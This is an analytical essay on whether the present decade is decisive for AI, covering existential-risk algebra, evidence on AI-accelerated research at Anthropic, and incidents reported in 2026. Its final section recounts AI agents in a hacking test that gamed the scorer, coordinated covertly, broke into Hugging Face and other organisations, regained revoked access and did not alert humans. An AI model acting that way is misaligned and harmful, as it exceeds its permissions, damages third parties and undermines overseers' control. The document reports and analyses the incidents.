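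The philosopher David Thorstad has questioned whether surviving a dangerous century is worth as much as people like Parfit and Ord suppose. His argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose every century is worth an amount *v* and carries the same risk *r* of ending civilization. If people get through this century, the expected value of it and everything after it is *v/r*. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of getting through by *fr*, so the gain is

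fr × v/r = fv

Halving this century's risk is worth half a century of civilization, whether the risk is 1% or 20%, because two effects cancel out. A higher risk means that people have more danger to remove now, but also a shorter future to save, since they will probably die out in a later century.

The answer changes greatly if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Getting through this century is then worth 1,000*v*. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of getting through by 10 percentage points, so it is worth 100*v*, or 200 times as much as before. The stakes are therefore astronomical only if the danger is high now and ends soon.

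Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting a period of high existential risk to end, such as people becoming wiser or spreading to other planets. MacAskill also doubts that settling other planets would reduce the risk much. A settlement on Mars would survive an asteroid that destroyed life on Earth, but the annual chance of such a collision is about one in 100 million, and a second planet would add little protection against a hostile superintelligence.

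The same algebra applies to losing control of AI. If AI systems could take over in any later century as easily as in this one, preventing a takeover now only delays the risk. Prevention would achieve much more if people used the extra time to solve alignment permanently or build institutions that kept later systems under control. So anyone who claims that everything depends on this century has to explain why the next one will be safer. The choice still matters if Thorstad is right, because even *fv* is a share of a whole century of human life, including the lives of people alive today.

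### Whether later generations could do better

MacAskill also argues, without relying on the prior, that influence has grown over time because knowledge has grown, and he expects both to continue. A well-educated European in 1600 believed in witches who could summon storms, had no modern science, and thought slavery natural. Most of us would rather he had left his money to us than spent it on improving the distant future. People in 2400 may think the same about us. MacAskill's examples of what we don't know include how resilient civilization is, how AI will develop, and how to forecast more than a few years ahead.

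Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits with influencing his ideas, disagreed in the discussion of the post. He pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the dangers of AI from the start, and that scientists in the early 20th century had worried about engineered plagues, yet almost nobody was working on either problem. He argued that founding a field does far more good than making an established one 1% larger, so an altruist in 1960 might have achieved more than one today.

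Shulman gave two more reasons why influence should decline. Later populations may be vastly larger, so each person controls a smaller share of what happens. A lock-in may also have settled the question before later people arrive.

MacAskill accepted that these were powerful considerations, but answered that people need both an opportunity and enough knowledge to use it. If they lack either, they have no influence, however few they are. Both views could be right about different periods. Influence might rise while ignorance is the main obstacle, then fall once the number of people, or an earlier lock-in, becomes the main one.

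Mogensen thinks the argument from growing knowledge depends on an unclear line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts recruiting more altruists as investment but seems to count changing a society's values as spending, even though both work by changing what later people do. Mogensen also notes that the value of investing may have grown alongside the value of spending. If the two have always been equal, a rise in what spending can achieve is no reason to save.

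A donor can leave money to wiser people in 2400, but they can use it only if they still have a say in what happens. If AI might take away that say within decades, their greater wisdom is a reason to protect their ability to choose. One can accept all of MacAskill's claims about our ignorance and still conclude that some decisions about AI can't wait. Our ignorance does suggest preferring actions that leave later people free to change course over actions that commit them to our idea of a good future.

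### Earlier ages that thought themselves decisive

Chronocentrism is the habit of thinking that one's own age is the decisive one. The events around us are vivid, while future ones are unknown and past ones seem inevitable. MacAskill admits to an additional bias. He wants the world to do more about extinction risk, so he benefits if other people think the risk is high.

His best example is Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of the Chinese state of Qin. Li Si urged him to conquer the rival states at once, calling this "the one moment in 10,000 ages" and warning that if he let it pass, no later ruler could ever unite the country. Qin unified China in 221 BC, but the dynasty collapsed within about 15 years and China broke apart. A new dynasty, the Han, reunited it a few years later, so the moment Li Si described was important but not the only one.

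Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025) explains why his trend didn't last. Britain was entering the demographic transition, in which death rates fall before birth rates do, so population grows very fast for a while. Malthus mistook that temporary phase for a general law. The world's population will probably peak later this century at around 10.5 billion, and farmers can already grow enough food for that many people.

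Paul Ehrlich repeated the warning in 1968 and gave it a date. In early editions of his book *The Population Bomb*, quoted by the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, he wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death". There were famines in that decade, but none on that scale. Ehrlich had said the deaths would happen in spite of any emergency program, so he can't defend the failed prediction by saying that it led others to prevent the disaster.

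The scientists who worried about nuclear weapons were right. In June 1945, before anyone had tested an atomic bomb, a group in Chicago led by the physicist James Franck warned the US government that secrecy would protect its lead for only a few years and that using the bomb without warning would lead to an arms race. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Ord regards the arrival of nuclear weapons as the first time that people posed a greater risk to their own survival than nature did. The danger has lasted, though it has been less decisive than some feared, since humanity has survived.

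Evidence that we live at the hinge of history is weaker the more often people in ordinary centuries would have seen similar evidence. MacAskill supposes that people living at the hinge would certainly see apparently strong evidence of it, and that people in one out of every 100 ordinary centuries would too. Such evidence would then multiply the odds of living at the hinge by 100. He thinks one in 100 is a conservative estimate, citing the beginnings of Christianity and Islam, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. If ten ordinary centuries in 100 would have looked decisive to the people in them, the evidence would multiply the odds by only 10. That would raise Ord's starting probability of one in 20 to 34%, and a starting probability of one in a million to one in 100,000.

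This is a sensible discount for the general feeling that we live in extraordinary times, but it is too crude to apply to specific evidence. Franck's group relied on physics it understood well, and could say what a bomb would do and why other countries would build one. Malthus and Ehrlich extended a trend and underestimated how people would respond to it. Current warnings about AI use both kinds of reasoning. Researchers can study how the agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has observed a lock-in, so forecasting that AI will permanently take over still requires a good deal of extrapolation.

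### Pivotal or already decided

For people's choices to matter greatly, the outcome has to depend on them. We can write this as a difference between two probabilities, much as Dahl did for power:

D = P(people keep control, if they choose well) − P(people keep control, if they choose badly)

If the probabilities are 90% and 40%, *D* is 0.5 and the period is pivotal. After a point of no return, both might be 2%, and *D* would be zero. *D* would also be zero if AI turned out to be easy to control and both were 98%. As MacAskill says about extinction, a time of great danger isn't pivotal if no one can change the danger.

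People who warn about AI often say both that humans are losing power and that this is the most important time to act. These claims are consistent as long as the loss is unfinished. But if power has moved to AI and people can't get it back, the pivotal time came earlier, when someone could still have prevented the loss, and it may have passed unnoticed.

The present could be pivotal for some questions while others are already decided. It may be settled that AI will write most software but still open whether it will command armies. The answer could also differ between people. MacAskill's post quotes the writer C. S. Lewis, who imagined an age that gained the power to make its descendants whatever it pleased. Everyone born later would be weaker as a result, however good their machines, and even in that age only a few hundred people would really be in charge. If this decade is like that, it is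 pivotal for a handful of company heads and officials and already decided for everybody else, though humans still hold power.

The present cannot be pivotal for an outcome that has already been decisively settled, if both claims are about humanity as a whole. For example, someone who is 80% sure that people's choices now will greatly affect whether they keep the ability to overrule AI can be at most 20% sure that they have already lost it for good.

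## The argument from AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means that AI helps to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI. It is "full" when no human takes part. Many of the people who expect a decisive shift of power within a few years expect it to happen this way, because the process could leave others very little time to respond. Their argument has four premises:

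1. AI does a growing share of AI research.
2. This makes the research faster.
3. Faster research produces better AI, which makes the research faster again.
4. Whoever or whatever runs this loop gains an advantage that others can't match.

Most of the public evidence concerns one company, Anthropic. It is much more informative about the past year than about whether the loop of AI helping to build better AI will continue.

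### How much of the research AI does

Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its working software, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The figure leaves out abandoned drafts. But research also requires choosing a question, designing an experiment, waiting for it to run and working out what the result means.

In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so any bias in how they judge Claude's contribution affects the figure. A modest bias couldn't explain such a large rise, but the 26% could easily be noticeably wrong.

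OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct it and set the priorities. The claim is the company's own judgment, and OpenAI's agents have a high failure rate on its real research tasks. A system that often fails can still be useful if checking its work takes little effort.

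METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, got a more modest result when it tested six models on a "speedrun", a contest to train a language model as quickly as possible. The models started from a record set in March 2026, which people had already optimized heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000 per run. METR then estimated how much one could spend on each model before paying people became the better deal. The estimates ranged from nothing to $3,300, The Decoder reports. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR checked them, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made worthwhile contributions. Human speedrunners also spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work.

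Anthropic has built stronger models since then, but its staff describe a similar division of labor. They told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, and only to a small extent by doing research on its own. So AI does a growing share of AI research if assisting people counts as doing research.

### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

If AI takes over a share *p* of the work and does it *s* times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, then

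speed-up = 1 / (1 − p + p/s)

Making 30% of the work ten times faster makes the whole 1/(0.7 + 0.03), or 1.37, times as fast. Making that 30% instantaneous makes the whole only 1.43 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. If the 26% of research that Claude led in August had taken no time, and nothing else had changed, Anthropic's research would have gone 1.35 times as fast.

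Most of the possible speed-up therefore comes from automating the last few tasks that people still do, which are probably the hardest to automate. Automating half of the work can at most double the pace, while automating 90% can raise it up to tenfold and automating 99% up to a hundredfold.

But the formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same mix of work. When coding takes less effort, they can choose experiments that need a lot of code. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to account for this, starting from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did before AI.

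Eight times the code is not eight times the research. A simplified version of Kwa's argument starts with researchers who used to spend half of their time coding. If every experiment needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding would only let them do twice as many experiments, and so write twice as much code. They wrote eight times as much, so the proportions can't have been fixed. A common assumption in economics is instead that

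research = √(code × other work)

In this case they do best to keep spending half of their time coding. They produce eight times the code and the same amount of other work, so research rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If code substitutes for other work much less well than this formula assumes, coding must have sped up by far more than eight times, and by at least 23 times on Kwa's calculation. Researchers would then have moved much of their time to other bottlenecks, and research would still have more than doubled.

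The calculation depends on the extra code being worth writing. One participant in the discussion of Kwa's post suggested that a team might test many more product ideas and still find good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model said in informal Slack polls that they thought it made them about 12 times as productive, double what employees had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR considers these answers very weak evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, had already questioned an earlier poll, asking exactly what employees were asked and how long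 they spent answering. Such surveys are poor evidence in the other direction too. When Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that its models were *not* close to automating research, METR (2026) objected to the small sample and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no.

Even if the figure of 12 is accurate, it doesn't mean that Anthropic improves its models 12 times as fast, because even productive researchers have to wait for computers to run their experiments. If half of a project's time used to be waiting, making the other half 12 times as fast would make the whole project about 1.8 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)).

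### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From mid-August to late October, a small METR team studied Anthropic's internal data, including test scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

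METR relied partly on Anthropic's version of the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks. It found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If that share applies directly to the additional 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier rate.

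Several other estimates appeared in the same few months, and they look more contradictory than they are.

| Estimate | Speed-up | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's August risk report | below 2 | Early signs in the company's research |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 | The company's own unpublished figures |
| Anthropic's document for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 | Anthropic's own estimate |
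| Anthropic's document for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 | The index, without the newest unreleased models |
| METR, October | 1.9 | The index, with those models |
| METR, October | 1.4 | Benchmarks, with other companies' models included |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the 1.7 for Haiku because METR included new models that Anthropic hadn't released. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks. A result of 1.1 would mean hardly any speed-up.

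Anthropic was also answering a different question in August. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) sets out the threshold for AI-assisted research in Anthropic's safety policy. To meet it, Anthropic must observe or expect two years' worth of normal progress in one year. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or chips, caused a substantial part of the speedup, and the trend must look likely to bring even greater acceleration.

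In August, Anthropic believed that it had not met the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models had already met it by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this. The data are far too noisy for the gap between 1.97 and 2 to mean anything. On November 9, Anthropic wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. On November 10, it told investors that the company *had* met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the research is going. But the forecasts behind the second statement are largely secret.

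### Other explanations for the faster pace

A steeper line on a chart doesn't show why it got steeper. Todd's earlier analysis, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, listed several possible reasons. Anthropic had been behind on Epoch's index and may simply have caught up. It may have used an unusually large amount of computing power on one model, which brings forward progress that would have come anyway. Or its models may have learned general skills as agents, which raise scores on many tests at once.

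METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the speed-up. It is harder to rule out that Anthropic was catching up with other companies. When METR included those companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4, as one would expect if catching up explained part of Anthropic's gain. Training methods also matter. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR likewise thinks that causes other than AI-assisted research probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

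Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer of 2026, mainly because it was increasingly able to build its next generation. But METR's data show the pace changing from around October 2025, well before that, when other causes were at work. Amodei may still be right about what has kept the pace up.

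This argument depends heavily on models that outsiders can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the acceleration very seriously but concedes that someone who looks only at released models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. Three of them finished training between July and October. METR saw their scores but did not have unrestricted access to the models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

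The redactions are a weakness because they cover most of the reasoning behind the 80%. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat published in full, he said revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and show other companies how to go faster.

Anthropic had a reason to exaggerate, since it was about to sell shares and a company that improves its product twice as fast is worth more. But METR concluded that the company's public report in August had *understated* the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR takes donations and accepts no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models. I think it is likely, though not proved, that Anthropic has sped up moderately and that AI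 is a major cause.

### Whether the speed-up feeds on itself

In a feedback loop, each better model would speed up research again, so the line on the chart would curve upward. If AI assistance doubled the pace of research but then gave no further speedup, the line would become steeper once and stay straight afterwards. METR's public data show a line that steepens around October 2025, but one year of noisy scores is too little to determine whether it has also begun to curve.

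In a 2025 analysis for the research group Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a simple model to show what the answer depends on. Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when the total amount of research ever done doubles. Ideas usually get harder to find, and the lower *r* is, the faster this happens. Assume that AI does all the research, so software twice as good does research twice as fast.

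For software to double, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the AI doing it works twice as fast. The time it takes changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes six months, the next ones take this long:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
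| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 | 24 | 48 |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 1.5 | 6 months | 4.8 | 3.8 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 6 months | 4.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 |

Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on whether *r* is above or below 1. With an *r* of 0.5, it slows down even if AI does all of the research. With an *r* of 2, doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than 21 months. That can't happen, so *r* would have to fall or something else would have to run short.

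Computing power is the obvious candidate for a bottleneck. An AI researcher needs chips to test its ideas, and better software doesn't immediately produce more chips. The model can include this limit as a number *a* between 0 and 1, so that software twice as good makes research only 2^a times as fast. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 6 months, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months when *a* is 1, but 6.7 and 7.6 months when *a* is 0.5.

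Judging by Anthropic's figures, *a* may be low. If its staff were 12 times as productive and its overall pace had only doubled, *a* would be about 0.28, because 12^0.28 is roughly 2. Progress would then keep speeding up without more chips only if *r* exceeded 3.6. This estimate is weak because the figure of 12 comes from casual polls. If staff were actually 3 times as productive, *a* would be 0.63 and an *r* of 1.6 would be enough.

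METR looked for such limits and found no evidence of a significant one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, data, or computing power for training and experiments. For anyone who hoped shortages would slow progress, this is the most worrying part of its assessment. It is also among the least certain, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the details.

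Anthropic has no shortage, but it evidently does not expect software to improve itself without more hardware. By November, the company had committed to $900.9 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for computing, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. A loop that needs this much money and construction can still accelerate, but it depends on suppliers, lenders and power companies, any of which could slow it down.

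Another problem is that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, where a computer can check the answer. Naam's objection to benchmark forecasts, that scores improve faster than real work does, applies here too. If the remaining research tasks mostly require judgment, such as deciding which experiment is worth a month of computing time, the index could keep rising quickly while AI's contribution to research levels off. METR acknowledges that its index may exaggerate the real improvement, but adds that the estimate could also be too low if AI automates more kinds of research.

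So the speed-up may feed on itself, but there is no direct evidence of this yet. It wouldn't require full automation, and METR criticized Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility of substantial acceleration before then. But people are still involved at every step of the loop, and the value of *r* at any AI company is unknown.

### When AI might do all of the research

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wrote that models can't yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to "in the near future".

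Other forecasts are more specific. Benjamin Todd, who had doubted in his earlier analysis that a feedback loop was under way, later extended the trend in Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads. Mowshowitz quotes his result that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that research might be close to fully automated by the end of that year. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasting group, wrote the best-known scenario of this kind, *AI 2027*, and Mowshowitz puts METR's finding several months ahead of the scenario's timeline.

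The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), got much later dates. In its June 2026 results, the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century.

Some of this gap of more than 20 years comes from differences between the questions. The Institute's standard requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, so a system that could automate research at one company but was only a mediocre divorce lawyer would not meet it. The Institute also ran its survey in April and May, before METR went to Anthropic. But most respondents don't expect automated AI research to lead quickly to the automation of everything else, or they would have given earlier dates.

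Recent forecasts of how much AI would speed up research have tended to be too low. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. That is a reason to take early dates more seriously than one would have a year ago, but it doesn't justify simply extending Todd's trend, which starts from less than 1% in February and rests on only six months of ratings. AI's share of the work can rise quickly while it takes over the easier tasks and then stall well short of 100%. By Amdahl's law, research would become explosively fast only as that share neared 100%.

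### Who would gain the advantage

Leads of a few months are common in AI and have not let anyone dominate so far. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei thinks that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that Chinese models seldom trail them by more than six to 12 months. The argument is that a lead of the same length would give a far greater advantage once AI helps to build AI.

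Eth and Davidson's model shows when this is true. Suppose two companies have equally good software, and one fully automates its research three months before the other. If *r* is 2, the leader's software is 1.4 times as good as its rival's when the rival starts. About 16 months later it is seven times as good, although the rival is still only three months behind. If *r* is 0.5, the leader's software starts out 1.5 times as good, but after three and a half years it is only 1.07 times as good. A decisive lead therefore depends on the unproven claim that progress keeps speeding up.

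The calculation also leaves out copying. A rival could steal the leader's model, hire its researchers or work out its methods from what it publishes. Anthropic plainly considers this a danger, since it redacted METR's evidence partly to keep others from going faster and delayed its next model partly to protect it from theft. Anthropic also has competitors. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and November 18, and its employee Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement. If several companies run similar loops, all of their models might improve enormously without any company getting far ahead of the others.

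Companies act as if AI that helps to build AI would give them a real advantage, which is some evidence that they believe it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to "close the loop" and a warning that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. But Anthropic also held back Claude Mythos from February to June this year. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scornful of Amodei's calls for caution, quotes him as saying that the delay probably used up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months. Anthropic is unlikely to have waited that long if it was convinced that every week was decisive.

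If one company did pull far ahead of the others, the people who run it would at first hold the power. At Anthropic those people are the seven founders, who have 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. They can decide which model to train, how many chips it gets and whether to train it at all.

The advantage would pass to AI only if the founders lost the ability to redirect the research. They could lose it even if the models never refused an instruction. Anthropic warned investors that as Claude speeds up its work, the company "may lose visibility across certain processes" and that people may find them hard to understand and control. It has also admitted that in the past it noticed a significant acceleration only afterwards. If a research director approves 40 experiments a day that AI agents have designed, run and interpreted, she can still reject any of them.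 But if she can't tell a good one from a bad one, and rejecting them at random would put the company behind Google, she will approve nearly all of them, and the agents will in effect choose what the next model is like.

The agents would then influence the goals of their successors, which matters more for the balance of power than how quickly they arrive. In late November, critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand power to its AI systems in this way. thezvi replied that the real plan was to have no plan, and Amodei answered the critics at length.

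Anthropic's researchers have not reached that position. METR found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own, and people still decide what to build. The company also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, which it could not have done if it had lost control of the process. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't verify the original date, but a false statement about it in a prospectus would carry legal risk. For now, AI that helps to build AI has given more power to a small number of people at a few companies, and they can still stop it if they are willing to accept the losses.

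## The argument from AI systems that acted without permission

A company can stop its AI models only if it knows what they are doing. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took nine days to find out. Over the next two months, Anthropic, Google and Meta also reported that their models had entered other organizations' computers without permission.

The argument from these incidents is that AI already exercises power against people's will, because the agents pursued goals that nobody gave them, worked together, and affected third parties who had not agreed to be involved. The Hugging Face case is the best test of this argument because it was the largest incident and outsiders have studied it in detail.

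### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Its test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known weakness, which the agent must exploit to obtain a secret string called a flag. Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone and without internet access. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

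Many of the tasks were impossible, because the weakness didn't give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

On July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages for other agents and asked for help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two researchers at METR and one at Redwood Research, reconstructs what happened next from more than 70,000 messages and files and the records of about 1,300 agents. Roughly 1,200 agents found and used the message board. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed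 that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag, so hundreds of them began looking for ways to fool it.

Some agents thought that data stored at Hugging Face might show how the scorer worked. Early on July 11, one of them got private files out of the company's systems. Within hours, hundreds of others dropped their own projects to join in, and about 700 took part in total.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer rather than steal answers. They examined the reasoning that 100 agents, all of which joined at the busiest time, wrote out as they worked. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI emphasizes the search for solutions more, but the two accounts are compatible because most agents had both motives. The check that the agents were trying to beat did not exist. OpenAI's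 version of the test checked only the flag, so the agents could have passed days earlier by submitting it.

According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and keys, read a limited amount of private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private test data to a public page. Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

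Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself and shut the agents out on July 13. Three days later it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. The company did not yet know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned to the company's own research systems, where they gained full control of a cluster of computers on July 19. This set off an alert, and the next day OpenAI connected the agents' activity to Hugging Face. The company stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the cluster. It shut down the last known version of the research model on July 29.

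### The other incidents

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests, and it found three incidents in which Claude had entered an outside organization's live systems. CyberScoop puts the number of affected runs at six. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Irregular, had left the test environment connected to the internet. The State of AI reports that the earliest incidents dated from April and that, according to Anthropic, two of the three organizations had not noticed.

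Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Its Muse model hacked another company during a test by Irregular, and Meta blamed a misconfiguration. In September, Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during a test in May, but only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists both cases, along with attempts to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI, said those attempts resembled the behavior of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

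ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* adds that an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research. This case may be important because the agent apparently wasn't assigned to hack anything. Britain's AI Security Institute has also published a report on unsanctioned behavior by agents during its hacking tests.

### Whether the agents had ends of their own

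OpenAI told its agents to pass a test, and they attacked Hugging Face in an attempt to pass it, though nobody had told them to attack. In that sense, the agents chose only the means to a goal that people had set. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Some of what the agents did is harder to explain this way. Agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them volunteered for experiments that would end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated until others urged it on, then concluded: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." OpenAI had not asked its agents to help each other pass, but it had trained models to cooperate on shared tasks. It believes this habit spread to situations where it didn't want cooperation.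 On that account, the aim of helping the group came from OpenAI's training.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they often recognized they were out of bounds. One wrote that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part, and one agent vetoed another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it considered this manipulative. But of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

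The agents did cooperate, but clumsily. A single agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and groups adopted rules for putting work on hold or vetoing it. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Agents also overwrote each other's work. They still ran experiments that no single agent could have done, such as one to learn what happens after an agent hands in its answer and shuts down.

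The evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about what happened. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied on AI agents to read most of the material, because there was far too much to read themselves. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators say they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. The basic facts of the break-in are more certain, because Hugging Face and OpenAI each investigated it too.

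### What happened when people responded

Getting one's way counts as power only if it happens despite resistance, and OpenAI resisted somewhat even before the attack. In late June, agents had gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI service that supplies software packages. On July 5, after their activity crashed the service, OpenAI took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials, erasing an earlier message board in the process. By July 8, agents had built a new board and were back on the internet.

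When people closed one route, the agents found another, as an opponent would. But the people in charge of OpenAI's response were repairing a damaged service. They didn't yet understand that the agents were communicating and had to be kept from regrouping.

Hugging Face knew it was dealing with an intruder, and when it cancelled the stolen credentials, the agents lost their access. One told the others that a credential no longer worked. Another guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. But Hugging Face did not face the attack at full strength, because a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended the agents' runs, but don't know what it was.

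| What the agents gained | When they had it | How they lost it |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator access to OpenAI's software package service | June 26 to July 5, and again from July 13 | OpenAI took the service offline, and later removed it from the research environment |
| The second message board | July 8 to 20 | OpenAI disabled it |
| A rented computing environment belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company | July 9 to 13 | Hugging Face contacted Modal |
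| Access to Hugging Face's servers | July 11 to 13 | Hugging Face shut the agents out |
| Full control of an OpenAI research cluster | July 19 to 20 | OpenAI removed the agents' access and began a rebuild |

The first row is the best evidence that the agents' gains could last. They recovered administrator access eight days after losing it. On July 19, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to get in again. A gain could therefore outlast both the agents that made it and the model they ran on. OpenAI ended the access by removing the service once it understood what was happening, and copied data is the only gain that nobody can reliably take back.

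The agents controlled very few resources of their own. They used other people's accounts and the Modal customer's environment to store files and send requests, but their model ran on OpenAI's computers, at OpenAI's expense. Each agent had a limited budget, and some passed their notes to other agents as theirs ran out. OpenAI could have ended the attack at any time by stopping the test.

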